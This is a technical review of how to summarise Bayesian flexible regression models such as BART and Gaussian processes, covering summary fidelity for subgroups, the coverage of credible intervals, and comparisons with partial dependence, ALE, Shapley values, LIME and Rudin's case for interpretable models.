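### Good averages and badly served groups

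Both measures average over all the locations, so they can look good while the summary is wrong about a small group. If all the misfit falls on a share q of the locations, the typical error there is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - R^2_\gamma}{q}}$$

standard deviations of f. With an R² of 98%, a group containing 5% of the cases could have a typical error of 0.63 standard deviations. In the health data, that would be about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, roughly nine times the largest average error that Linero's residual tree found. The tree therefore supplies information that the 98% can't.

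In practice, summaries do match their models less closely for some groups of people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) approximated classifiers with additive functions and small trees on four data sets, and measured how often each approximation gave the same yes-or-no answer as its classifier. Agreement for the worst-served group was between 0 and 13.5 percentage points below the average. The gap was largest for an additive summary of a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, with the students grouped by race.

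Fidelity was not always lowest for the smallest group, so checking only minorities would have missed some of the gaps. Including equal numbers from every group in the data used to fit the trees did not reliably narrow them. These models were classifiers rather than Bayesian regression models, but fitting a posterior summary by least squares does nothing to prevent the same problem in small groups.

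Summary R² within a group can also mislead, because it depends partly on how much f varies there. Eshbaugh trained a network on an older set of California housing data, using only the middle 80% of incomes. The linear surrogate's R² was about 65% in that range and 29% in the poorest tenth, which Eshbaugh describes as a collapse. The surrogate was worse at describing how the network distinguished between poor areas, but replacing the network with it increased the typical prediction error by only 23% there, compared with 38% in the middle range.

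It is therefore better to also report a group's errors in the outcome's units. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of cases for which a local approximation is acceptable and flagging regions where a global one is unreliable. For a posterior summary, the analyst can average f − γ within a group for each posterior draw, then use those averages to form a credible interval for the group's average error.

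Errors within a group can still cancel in the average. In the earlier table for the logical AND, the additive summary is too high for half of the cases with x₁ = 1 and too low for the other half, so the average error in that group is zero even though the typical size of the error is 0.25. Fitting a second tree to the squared residuals is a simple way to look for such groups, because squared residuals cannot cancel.

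## Can the uncertainty bands be trusted?

Woody and colleagues call the posteriors of their summaries valid, which could mean any of three things:

1. Given the full model and the data, the projected posterior is the right distribution for the summary.
2. Over many repeated data sets, a 95% interval contains the true summary about 95% of the time. This rate is the interval's coverage, and the true summary is the best simple approximation to the true f.
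3. The intervals remain valid after the analyst has tried many summaries and kept one.

The argument shows that the projected posterior is correct given the full model, and it offers some protection when the analyst searches for a summary. But it establishes little about coverage, which can be very poor even when the true function is a straight line.

### Using the data once

If the model and the prior are correct, the posterior for f is correct. Once the analyst has fixed the locations, the summary class and the penalty, the summary depends only on f, so its projected posterior is correct too. This holds however many summaries the analyst computes, because computing them doesn't change the posterior for f.

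This conclusion also holds under repeated sampling. Suppose we draw f from the prior and then draw the outcomes from the model. For any resulting dataset, each 95% interval has a 95% posterior probability of containing its true summary. So even if an analyst uses the data to pick one of those intervals, the chosen interval will contain its true summary 95% of the time.

But this is an average over functions drawn from the prior, while the real f is one fixed function. Suppose an analyst estimates 20 slopes, each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, and reports the 95% interval for the estimate furthest from zero. With a flat prior, each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96. If all the true slopes are zero, the reported interval contains the true slope only when all 20 estimates lie within 1.96 of zero, which has probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

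That analyst used the data only once. If the true slopes had instead come from a standard normal distribution and the prior had matched it, the posterior would have halved every estimate, and the reported interval would have contained the true slope 95% of the time. The protection against searching comes from a prior that shrinks the estimates by about the right amount, which using the data once doesn't guarantee.

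Woody and colleagues make a fairly modest claim, which seems right. They place their method between confirmatory and exploratory analysis, and say that it gives the analyst less freedom than fitting one model after another to the outcomes.

### What the argument takes for granted

The uncertainty bands can be trusted only if the full model is good. If a model is so flexible that it reproduces every outcome exactly and has no uncertainty left, its linear summary has the same coefficients as an ordinary regression on the outcomes, but with intervals of zero width. Woody and colleagues warn that a model that fits the noise will leave too little variation in the summary, and that any other bias in f will carry over to it.

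Real analyses sometimes use the data more than once. The analysis of California house prices estimated the kernel's parameters from the data, then used the same data to compute the posterior. The effect is probably small with 7,481 tracts, but the intervals omit the uncertainty about those parameters. An analyst who revises the full model after seeing a disappointing summary also reuses the outcomes in a way the argument doesn't cover.

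The posterior also doesn't determine which summary to report. If that choice depends on the data, so does the meaning of the reported numbers. In the crime data, the coefficient of one year's police spending changed meaning when the summary no longer included the other year's. With another sample, the summary might have included both years, and an interval from the first sample would then not apply to the coefficient in the second.

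Finally, the projected posterior treats the predictive locations as fixed, so it omits the sample-to-sample variation shown in the earlier example with f(x) = x². The Bayesian bootstrap can restore this uncertainty. It represents the unknown distribution of the data by random weights on the observed cases, with every set of positive weights that sums to one equally likely (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023, *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*). An analyst can draw new weights for each posterior draw of f and use them in the weighted least-squares formula. In the x² example, this would give the slope a standard deviation of roughly the missing 0.32.

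Nott and colleagues review a wider literature on projecting a flexible posterior onto a parametric model that the analyst knows to be wrong. This approach is attractive because only the flexible model needs a prior. A prior on the slope of a line is hard to interpret if nobody believes f is linear, but the slope of the line closest to f is well defined. The methods in this literature mostly project a distribution for the complete data, often from the Bayesian bootstrap, so they already include uncertainty about the inputs.

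### When the truth is a straight line

Statisticians try to prove a Bernstein-von Mises theorem to show that credible intervals have the right coverage in large samples. When such a theorem holds, the posterior for a quantity approaches a normal distribution as the data accumulate. That distribution is centred on an efficient estimate and has the estimate's variance, so credible intervals become ordinary confidence intervals. *A Bernstein-von Mises theorem for smooth functionals in semiparametric models* (2013), by Castillo and Rousseau, gives general conditions under which this holds for quantities computed from an unknown function, where it is harder to prove than in models with a few parameters.

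Linero proves one for linear summaries of a Gaussian process with the kernel

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_\beta^2\, x^\top x' + a\, e^{-\rho \|x - x'\|^2}.$$

The first term allows a linear trend, and the second allows curvature. If the true function is linear, the projected posterior of the coefficients approaches a normal distribution centred on the ordinary least-squares estimate, with the least-squares variance. In large samples, an analyst who allowed for curvature therefore gets the same intervals as one who knew the function was linear.

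The theorem assumes that the noise variance is known and that the kernel's constants are positive and fixed in advance. It also assumes that predictions are made at the training inputs, and that these are random draws from a distribution in which no input is an exact combination of the others. Most real analyses estimate the noise variance and the kernel's constants, so they don't quite meet these assumptions.

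Linero then tested how much the linear term matters. The simulated outcomes were the sum of five independent standard normal inputs, each multiplied by 1.55, plus noise with variance 1. Three Gaussian processes with different kernels fitted these data:

- the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖), which produces rough functions
- the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²)
- the squared-exponential kernel plus the linear term 100xᵀx′

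Only the kernel with the linear term gave 95% intervals with close to 95% coverage for the first coefficient. With the other two kernels, the posterior variance approached the efficient value as the sample grew, so the intervals ended up about the right width. But the estimates remained badly biased even in very large samples, which left those intervals centred too far from the true value.

### How shrinkage reaches the coefficients

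The bias comes from the prior on f. As before, A = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is the matrix that turns fitted values into coefficients. With a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean of f at the training inputs is K(K + I)⁻¹y, so the projected coefficients have the posterior mean

$$A K (K+I)^{-1} y = \hat\beta_{LS} - A (K+I)^{-1} y.$$

The last term is the shrinkage. A Gaussian process multiplies each pattern in the outcomes by λ/(λ + 1), where λ is the variance that the kernel gives to that pattern (an eigenvalue of K). A pattern with a large λ barely changes, while one with λ = 1 is halved. If the linear trend shrinks, its coefficients shrink too.

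With five inputs, the squared-exponential kernel gives the linear trend little variance, because a trend links all the values of f and the model treats most of them as nearly uncorrelated. Most pairs of cases are far apart, and the kernel between two random cases averages only 5^(−5/2), or about 0.018. A calculation for Linero's set-up gives the trend an average λ of 1 + 0.00716(N − 1) with N observations, and implies a bias of at least 1.55/(1 + λ) towards zero.

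| Observations | Standard error of least squares | Smallest possible bias | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.17 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 2.1 |

The bias eventually disappears, but for a long time the standard error shrinks nearly as fast. Even with 10,000 observations, the interval would miss the true coefficient more than half the time. Adding the linear term makes λ grow at least in proportion to N, with a large multiplier, so the bias is only about 0.0002 at 100 observations.

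A model can have this problem and still give reasonable intervals for individual predictions, because the interval for f at one input is wide enough to contain the true value despite moderate shrinkage. A coefficient averages over the inputs, which reduces random errors but not a shared bias. Good coverage for f(x), such as BART had in the simulation by Chipman and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence of good coverage for a summary.

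The formula also gives an easy check for shrinkage. The least-squares coefficients minus the projected ones equal A(y − f̂), the coefficients from regressing the full model's residuals on the inputs. If those residuals still have a clear linear trend, the full model has shrunk that trend. In the health survey, the two slopes for body mass index agreed, so shrinkage was probably not a problem there.

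For yes-or-no outcomes, Linero proves a similar theorem that holds when a logistic regression is correct. The theorem uses a weighted projection, which makes the mathematics easier. In practice, Linero recommends minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, which was far less biased in experiments.

### When the truth is curved

People summarise flexible models because they suspect that the truth isn't linear, so a theorem that allows for nonlinearity is more relevant. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (Xie and Xu, 2018) provides one in a different field, the calibration of simulators. Engineers want to choose a simulator's parameters θ so that its output g(x, θ) is as close as possible to a real physical system f(x), knowing that no choice will match it perfectly. Xie and Xu put a Gaussian process prior on f and, for each posterior draw, find the θ that minimises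 the squared difference over the whole input space. If g is linear in x with coefficients θ, this is a linear posterior summary.

They prove that the posterior of θ becomes normal and efficient even when the simulator is wrong. The noise variance is again treated as known, and there are several further conditions:

- The inputs are random draws from a uniform distribution over a cube. (The proof extends to other known distributions whose density stays away from zero and infinity.)
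- The smoothness α of the true function, roughly the number of derivatives it has, exceeds half the number of inputs, and the kernel has the matching smoothness.
- There is a single best θ, away from the edge of its allowed range, and the squared difference curves upwards around it in every direction.
- The simulator changes smoothly with θ and x.

The smoothness condition quickly becomes demanding as inputs are added, and 20 inputs require more than ten derivatives. The Matérn kernel has no linear term, so in theory one isn't always necessary. But this result holds in the limit, and the three-kernel simulation shows how far away the limit can be.

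For a linear summary, the limiting variance in the theorem reduces to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, E[x x^\top]^{-1}.$$

Only the noise variance σ² appears. The misfit of the line adds nothing, because the distribution of the inputs is known, so the best line for a given f is determined exactly. Ordinary regression, by contrast, counts the misfit as noise.

This is probably most of the reason the intervals for California's linear summary were about 30% narrower than those from ordinary regression. The line's typical error was 1.57 times the noise standard deviation, so intervals based on the noise alone should be about 1 − 1/1.57, or 36%, narrower. Woody and colleagues are right to expect narrower intervals, as long as the question is about these tracts. An analyst who treated the tracts as a sample from a larger population would need to add the uncertainty about the inputs, which would make the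 intervals somewhat wider.

In the same comparison, the projected coefficients were also generally closer to zero than those from ordinary regression, which Woody and colleagues attribute to shrinkage by the Gaussian process prior. Their kernel includes a linear term, but they estimated its size from the data, so it may be too small to prevent the prior from shrinking the trend. The residual regression described above would show whether the shift is large compared with the intervals.

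### What the theory covers for BART

BART builds f from steps, and this limits what anyone has been able to prove. Ročková (2019), in *On Semi-parametric Bernstein-von Mises Theorems for BART*, studies weighted averages of f over the training inputs,

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n a(x_i) f(x_i).$$

Every coefficient of a linear summary has this form, with weights a(x_i) that are linear in the inputs. The proof works only if the trees' step functions can approximate both f and the weights closely enough that the product of the two errors goes to zero faster than 1/√n.

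With one input, this works for a slope if the true function is fairly regular but does not look smoother than it is. A function that is nearly constant over a long stretch violates the second condition, because the trees then tend to split too little there. Ročková proves the result for a single tree and says that it extends to sums of trees.

With two or more inputs, step functions approximate linear weights too coarsely for the proof to work. They reproduce constant weights exactly, so the theorem still applies to the plain average of f, which is the intercept in a linear summary with centred inputs. It doesn't apply to the slopes, which are what readers want. The theorem also uses a prior whose leaf values become more variable as a tree grows, unlike BART's default. The slopes may still have good coverage, but this proof can't guarantee it.

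There is better evidence of trouble when the locations differ from the cases with observed outcomes. *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (Breunig, Liu and Yu, 2026) estimates a population average when some outcomes are missing and the chance of being missing depends on the inputs. The analyst uses BART to fit f to the complete cases, then averages f over everyone. An existing method corrects each posterior draw by adding the residuals of the observed cases, weighted by 1/π(x), where π(x) is a case's estimated probability of being observed.

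They prove that even the corrected posterior can keep a bias. With R = 1 for observed cases and 0 for missing ones, the bias in a draw f is the average of

$$\left(1 - \frac{R}{\pi(x)}\right)\big(f(x) - f_0(x)\big),$$

where f₀ is the true function. The first factor averages zero, so the product would nearly vanish for an f chosen without looking at the data. BART chooses f using these very cases, though, and its errors can line up with who was observed. When the set of plausible functions is too rich, standard theory no longer guarantees that this overlap is negligible.

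The proposed method, RoBART, estimates the bias of each draw and subtracts it. To estimate the bias, it replaces f₀ with the prediction of a second BART model trained on separate data. The centre of the corrected posterior then equals a standard "doubly robust" estimate, in which a good model of the missing outcomes can compensate for a weaker model of who is missing, or vice versa. In the more complex simulations, intervals from standard BART and from the existing correction could fall well short of their stated coverage, while RoBART's stayed closer to it.

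Breunig and colleagues develop the correction for averages and treatment effects rather than for the coefficients of summaries. A similar correction would be pointless at the training inputs, where every outcome is observed, because it would cancel out the full model. Adding the projected residuals A(y − f) to the coefficients Af of any draw gives Ay, the ordinary least squares coefficients. A correction of this kind is more promising for locations without outcomes, such as next year's loan applicants.

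Adding a linear function to BART is another option. Linero proves that if the true function is linear, the posterior probability that any tree splits tends to zero as the sample grows, which leaves an ordinary linear regression with the right intervals. The proof gives the data slightly less weight to simplify the mathematics. The theorem only requires the prior to give some probability to an ensemble without splits. With BART's default settings and 200 trees, that probability is 0.05²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶⁰, so the theorem may not be informative at ordinary sample sizes.

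Linero's simulations are more reassuring. With 64 to 4,096 observations and a linear true function, the combined model estimated f as accurately as linear regression did. When the true function also had a squared term, the combined model was more accurate than either linear regression or BART alone. These simulations measured error rather than coverage, and used only five data sets per setting.

### Additive and tree summaries

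None of these theorems covers the additive bands as analysts usually compute them. An additive summary with a fixed set of basis functions and no penalty is a linear summary in transformed inputs, so the theorem by Xie and Xu should apply if the basis functions are smooth enough. But analysts usually add a roughness penalty and use the data to set its strength, so the amount of smoothing changes from sample to sample. A proof would have to show that the smoothing bias is small compared with the width of the bands.

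A 95% percentile band contains the curve with 95% probability at each input value, not at all of them at once. If a curve had ten effectively independent parts, it would stay inside the whole band only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Trees raise a more basic difficulty. The theorems rely on the best summary changing smoothly with f, but a tree's best split can jump when f changes only slightly. Posterior draw C from the earlier example had two equally good splits, which violates the condition that there is a single best θ. Keeping the splits fixed and computing intervals only for the leaf averages avoids these jumps. But the weights in a leaf average drop abruptly to zero at the edge of the leaf, and Ročková's theorem requires continuous weights.

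Even the interval for summary R² can miss the true value every time. If the true function is exactly linear, the true summary R² is 1. Draws from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential term are always slightly nonlinear, so every draw's R² is below 1, and so is the upper end of the interval.

### Checks that an analyst can run

The most direct check is a simulation in which the true summary is known. The analyst treats the posterior mean of f as the truth, adds simulated noise to it to create new outcomes at the same inputs, and computes the summary of the posterior mean. The analyst then refits the full model to the new outcomes, projects its draws, and records whether each interval contains the known summary. With 200 repetitions, each using new noise, the estimated coverage of a 95% interval has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Each repetition requires a fit of the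 full model, so this check suits small data sets or fast software.

This simulation tends to be too easy a test because the posterior mean is already shrunk. Adding the least-squares fit of the residuals, XA(y − f̂), to the posterior mean restores the full linear trend and makes the test harder. Drawing the truth from the prior would be much less informative, because coverage is then correct by construction. Poor coverage in that case would suggest faulty software or a sampler that hasn't run long enough.

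Adding a linear term to the model is an easy safeguard for anyone who plans to report a linear summary. In a Gaussian process, the analyst adds it to the kernel with a large prior variance. For BART, Linero's package *SoftBart* fits the linear term and the trees together. Linero also suggests forcing the flexible part to be uncorrelated with the inputs in the sample, so that it can't absorb the linear trend. The theorems don't require this constraint, but it helps the sampler and makes it easier to shrink the flexible part when the linear term is enough to fit the data.

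It also helps to fit the full model under several reasonable priors, such as kernels with different smoothness or BART with different leaf variances, and to project each fit at the same locations. If changing the prior moves a coefficient by more than the width of its interval, the interval leaves out an important source of uncertainty. Agreement between priors is less conclusive, because the squared-exponential and Laplace kernels both gave biased coefficients in Linero's simulation. At least one of these priors should therefore leave the linear trend almost unshrunk.

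## Why not use another explanation method, or a simple model from the start?

Partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, LIME and Shapley values are more widely known than posterior summaries, and most can also show the uncertainty in BART or a Gaussian process. Some researchers object to explaining complicated models at all, and would fit a readable one from the start.

A single function is enough to show how the explanation methods differ. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, use

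$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2.$$

Suppose that both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. The average of f over the cases is then 1.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A partial dependence plot shows what the average prediction would be if every case had the same value v of one input and kept its other inputs:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n f(v, x_{i,-j}),$$

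where x_{i,−j} contains case i's values of all the inputs except j. The software repeats the calculation for a grid of values v. In the example, the plot for x₁ is a straight line with slope 1, because x₂ averages zero and the product term cancels. The plot for x₂ is flat.

These averages can include cases that never occur. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) gives an example with 200 cases in which two inputs between 0 and 1 are almost equal. To compute the partial dependence at x₁ = 0.3, the software pairs 0.3 with every observed x₂, including values near 1. The model has no data there, so it extrapolates.

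Averaging only over the cases with x₁ near 0.3 would avoid this, but those cases also have x₂ near 0.3, so the curve would mix the effects of the two inputs. Apley's ALE plots average differences between predictions instead. The software divides the range of x_j into short intervals. For each case in an interval, it predicts with x_j at the upper end and at the lower end, keeping the other inputs unchanged, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. It averages these differences within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero.

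In the example, f changes with x₁ at the rate 1 + 2x₂. Among cases with x₁ = v, x₂ averages v/2, so the average rate is 1 + v. Accumulating this rate over x₁ gives the curve x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2. The same steps give (x₂² − 1)/2 for x₂, where partial dependence shows no effect.

### Shapley values

Shapley values explain one prediction at a time. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the p inputs, and the payoff is the difference between a case's prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the inputs in the set S have the case's own values and the others vary. Input j then receives

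$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The weights average the change over every possible order of fixing the inputs. For example, the prediction at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2 is 10. Fixing x₁ first moves the average from 1 to 2, a change of 1. Fixing it after x₂ moves the average from 0 to 10, a change of 10. The Shapley value of x₁ is the mean of these changes, 5.5, and x₂ receives the remaining 3.5 of the total change from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues write an input's Shapley value in general as its main effect plus half of each two-way interaction that includes it, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

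*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) describes how SHAP, the best-known explanation software, works. SHAP builds artificial cases that take some inputs from the case under study and the rest from a baseline case. An exact answer for a model with p inputs requires 2ᵖ combinations. With several baseline cases, SHAP averages the results.

The analyst also has to decide how the other inputs vary. Most software lets them vary independently of the fixed inputs, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). Using their conditional distribution given the fixed inputs instead avoids implausible combinations but can credit an input that the model ignores. If f were x₁, with the same correlation of 0.5, x₂ would receive x₂/4, because knowing x₂ helps to predict x₁. Measures of a variable's overall importance have the same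 problem. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that marginal and conditional versions often give drastically different results when inputs are highly correlated.

### Four answers for the same function

The table applies each method to two cases. The additive summary has no smoothness penalty, and its curves are x₁ + 0.8(x₁² − 1) and 0.8(x₂² − 1). All figures are relative to an average, so the correct totals are 9 and −7.

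| Method | x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2 | x₁ = 2, x₂ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Accumulated local effects | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 |
| Additive summary | 4.4 + 2.4 = 6.8 | 4.4 + 2.4 = 6.8 |
| Shapley values | 5.5 + 3.5 = 9 | −2.5 − 4.5 = −7 |

These results are all valid, but they measure different things. Partial dependence gives the average prediction if everyone had x₁ = 2. ALE measures how predictions change with x₁ among people who actually have roughly that value. The additive summary is the sum of curves that is closest to f over the whole population, and Shapley values divide one person's prediction among the inputs. If the inputs were independent, the first three methods would all give a line for x₁ and a flat curve for x₂, but the Shapley values of x₁ would still depend on x₂.

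The additive summary reproduces 70% of the variance of f. Summing the ALE curves would reproduce about 63%, and summing the partial dependence curves would reproduce 17%, but neither method is designed to approximate f.

Shapley values always add up to the exact prediction, while a summary may only approximate it. But they give the reader a list of numbers for each case and no function to apply to the next one. The numbers are also easy to misread. In the first case, x₁ has a Shapley value of 5.5, but lowering x₁ from 2 to 0 would lower the prediction by 10.

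Analysts can combine the methods. In *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions*, Zhu and Rastelli (2026) fitted BART to data on 30 Chinese provinces from 2000 to 2022 and used both partial dependence and Shapley values. Carbon emissions per unit of GDP first rose and then fell as green finance developed. But where energy consumption was high, more green finance went with lower emissions, a difference that a single average curve can't show.

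### Ranking inputs with Shapley effects

Shapley's formula can also divide the variance of f among the inputs. The resulting shares, called Shapley effects, add up to the total variance even when the inputs are correlated. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) explains that when the inputs are independent, each interaction's variance is shared equally among the inputs involved. In the earlier function where split counts were misleading, x₃ would get 75% of the variance and the two interacting inputs would get 12.5% each, even though each of those two has a best linear coefficient of zero.

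Horiguchi and Pratola, in *Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings*, compute these effects for every BART draw, and take the middle 95% of the values as a credible interval. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true effects as the data accumulate, under conditions on f and the prior. (That alone doesn't establish the intervals' coverage.)

With ten inputs and 1,000 draws, the exact calculation needs about a million variance terms. Horiguchi and Pratola reduce this to 20,000 by using one random subset for each input in each draw. This shortcut adds sampling noise to the posterior spread. They test the method with up to 500 inputs.

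Shapley values can be estimated correctly by drawing a random order of the inputs and using those that come before input j. Including each other input with probability 0.5, which the article treats as equivalent, gives different weights. With three inputs, it gives each of the four subsets of the other two a probability of 1/4, whereas Shapley's weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single input and 1/3 for the pair. Each input would then get a quarter of a three-way interaction instead of a third.

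### LIME and local summaries

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which samples artificial neighbours of a case, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a short linear function to those predictions, giving closer neighbours more weight. In the example function, the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 5 and 4 near x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2, and −3 and 4 near x₁ = 2, x₂ = −2. A local linear summary gives much the same information, with a posterior for each slope.

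A neighbourhood can be too small. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME's linear function can degenerate as the weights concentrate on the case itself. Small neighbourhoods are also a problem for BART because each draw is made of flat steps, with a slope of zero almost everywhere. A local summary of BART therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to contain many steps.

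LIME's explanations also vary with the sampled neighbours. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) attaches credible intervals to them and uses the intervals to decide how many neighbours to sample. These intervals describe uncertainty about the explanation of a fixed model, whereas a projected posterior describes uncertainty about f itself. Sampling more neighbours narrows the intervals even if the data provide little information about f near the case.

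### Are summaries cheaper, safer and better at uncertainty?

Woody and colleagues criticise partial dependence and related methods for needing a great many model predictions, and say it is unclear how to carry the model's uncertainty through them. They also say that LIME queries the model repeatedly, while their own method uses it only at specified locations.

An additive summary requires fewer model predictions than partial dependence or ALE. With n training points and a grid of K values, partial dependence requires K × n predictions per input, and ALE requires 2n regardless of the grid size. An additive summary at the training points requires n predictions for all the inputs together, and the sampler has usually stored them already. For the 7,481 California tracts, with five inputs and 50 grid values, partial dependence requires 1.9 million predictions per posterior draw, ALE 75,000 and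 the summary 7,481. Apley timed partial dependence and ALE on a model with 6,000 trees and data on 30,162 people. Each partial dependence curve took about nine minutes and each ALE curve nine seconds, and the curves were nearly identical.

For BART, the gap may be closing. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, goes through each tree once to record which cases could reach each leaf, then looks up the averages. Its running time grows with the number of cases plus the number of points to explain, instead of their product. The running time also includes a factor of 2 raised to the sum of the tree's depth and the number of inputs it uses, which is only 16 for a tree of depth 2 with two inputs. BART's trees are about that small, so FastPD should suit them well, but it doesn't help with a Gaussian process.

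The same paper describes a problem for BART users with the fastest version of SHAP for trees, which estimates averages from the number of cases in each branch. When inputs are correlated, this version can give different Shapley values to two trees with identical predictions. Many different collections of trees add up to the same BART function, so the explanation could change even if the predictions stay the same.

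A summary avoids artificial inputs only if the analyst uses observed cases. Woody and colleagues used synthetic tracts for their local summaries of California, so their method had no advantage over LIME in this respect in that application.

The criticism about uncertainty is wrong for Bayesian models. Averaging one posterior draw of f over the cases gives a posterior draw of the partial dependence curve, as Chipman and colleagues had already explained. *SoftBart* (2022) notes that its software, like other BART packages, returns such draws. ALE curves and Shapley values are also linear in f, so the same approach works for them. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025), for example, computes 95% credible intervals for Shapley values from BART.

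In *Explaining the Uncertain*, Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) prove that the Shapley values of a Gaussian process's prediction have a joint normal distribution. Its mean and covariance are Am and AVAᵀ, the same form as for a linear summary's coefficients, but with a different matrix A and with the averages v(S) in place of f. They caution against using Shapley's formula to divide up the prediction's variance instead, because that explains where the variance comes from, not how uncertain each Shapley value is. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives a faster exact calculation for Gaussian processes built from separate main effects and interactions.

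The order of averaging and taking percentiles matters here too. *bartMachine* describes computing a band for partial dependence by taking a percentile of the draws at each case and then averaging the percentiles. In the three-draw example, the draws' averages over the three inputs are 1.67, 1.67 and 2, so they range from 1.67 to 2. Averaging the lowest and highest values at each input would instead give a range from 1 to 2.67, which is far too wide because draws that are high at one input are low at another.

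The intervals from any explanation method can't be better than the full model. *BARTSIMP* (2023), which extends BART to spatial data, plots partial dependence with 95% intervals for six inputs. Ordinary BART gave similar curves but much narrower intervals, which is consistent with the article's other evidence that ordinary BART understated the uncertainty in that setting.

Summaries still have some advantages. They are quick, they can take whatever form suits the question, and their R² measures how closely they match the original model's predictions. A partial dependence plot doesn't come with such a measure, though an analyst could compute one.

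### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on a second model to explain the first. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the model. If it doesn't match, it is wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust the explanation or the model.

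An approximation can closely match a model's predictions while using inputs the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

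A posterior summary can make this error. Suppose that a standardised age a takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and that f = a². Let g indicate membership of a group made up of the people with a = −1 or a = 1. The model does not use g, yet the best linear summary in a and g is γ = g, with a summary R² of 100%.

Measuring fidelity at these locations can't reveal the problem. The analyst has to change g while keeping age fixed, which creates people who don't exist in the data. Partial dependence does this, and its curve for g would be flat. Artificial inputs are a weakness when describing a population, but they are necessary for finding out which variables a model uses.

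Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful inputs. In Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more computing and more expertise to build.

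### A version of BART with readable parts

ANOVA-BART, the functional ANOVA version of BART by Park and colleagues, is the most direct test of that claim here. Each of its trees represents one main effect or one interaction and splits once on each input involved. A tree for a single input with a split at s has the value β below s and −βq/(1 − q) above it, where q is the share of cases below. If 75% of cases are below the split, the two values are β and −3β, which average zero over the cases. Trees for interactions multiply such factors together. The trees for the same inputs add up to a curve or surface with a credible band. The number of trees is learned from the data.

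Park and colleagues compared it with BART on seven data sets, using five random splits into training and test data. The first four rows show prediction errors, so lower is better. The last three show how well the model ranks cases in a yes-or-no problem, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data set | BART | ANOVA-BART |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 4.07 | 3.45 |
| Abalone | 2.20 | 2.11 |
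| Servo | 0.342 | 0.316 |
| Auto mpg | 2.70 | 2.49 |
| Breast | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Churn | 0.849 | 0.852 |
| Madelon | 0.765 | 0.866 |

ANOVA-BART has the better average every time, but most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between divisions. For Boston, the standard errors are 0.67 and 0.59. Only the gain on Madelon is large and clear. In simulations, BART was slightly better with 10 inputs and slightly worse with 50 or 100. The uncertainty scores were also close. On this evidence, the readable structure does not reduce accuracy, which supports Rudin.

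Nothing is lost between the model and its explanation, but how readable the result is depends on the data. The 13 inputs of the Boston data can produce 13 curves and 78 surfaces for pairs, before any larger interactions. On Madelon, the most important component was an interaction among three of 500 inputs. A user might well want a summary of this model too. Each component averages to zero over each input's own distribution, ignoring correlations, so the model's main effects match centred partial dependence curves rather than the best additive approximation.

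### When to summarise and when to start simple

Part of the disagreement with Rudin is about terminology. Rudin suggests calling approximations to a model's predictions "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and this describes a posterior summary. Users can also see how wrong the summary is on average from summary R² and interval inflation, and they can check any single case if they still have the full model.

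Fitting the flexible model first makes sense when the goal is to learn about a population. Researchers can summarise one posterior as a linear trend, a map and a list of interactions, whereas they can use a readable model only for the questions its form allows. Wanting a short answer also doesn't have to affect the fit, as Afrabandpey and colleagues argue. Some relationships, perhaps including the one behind California house prices, don't seem to have an equally accurate simple form.

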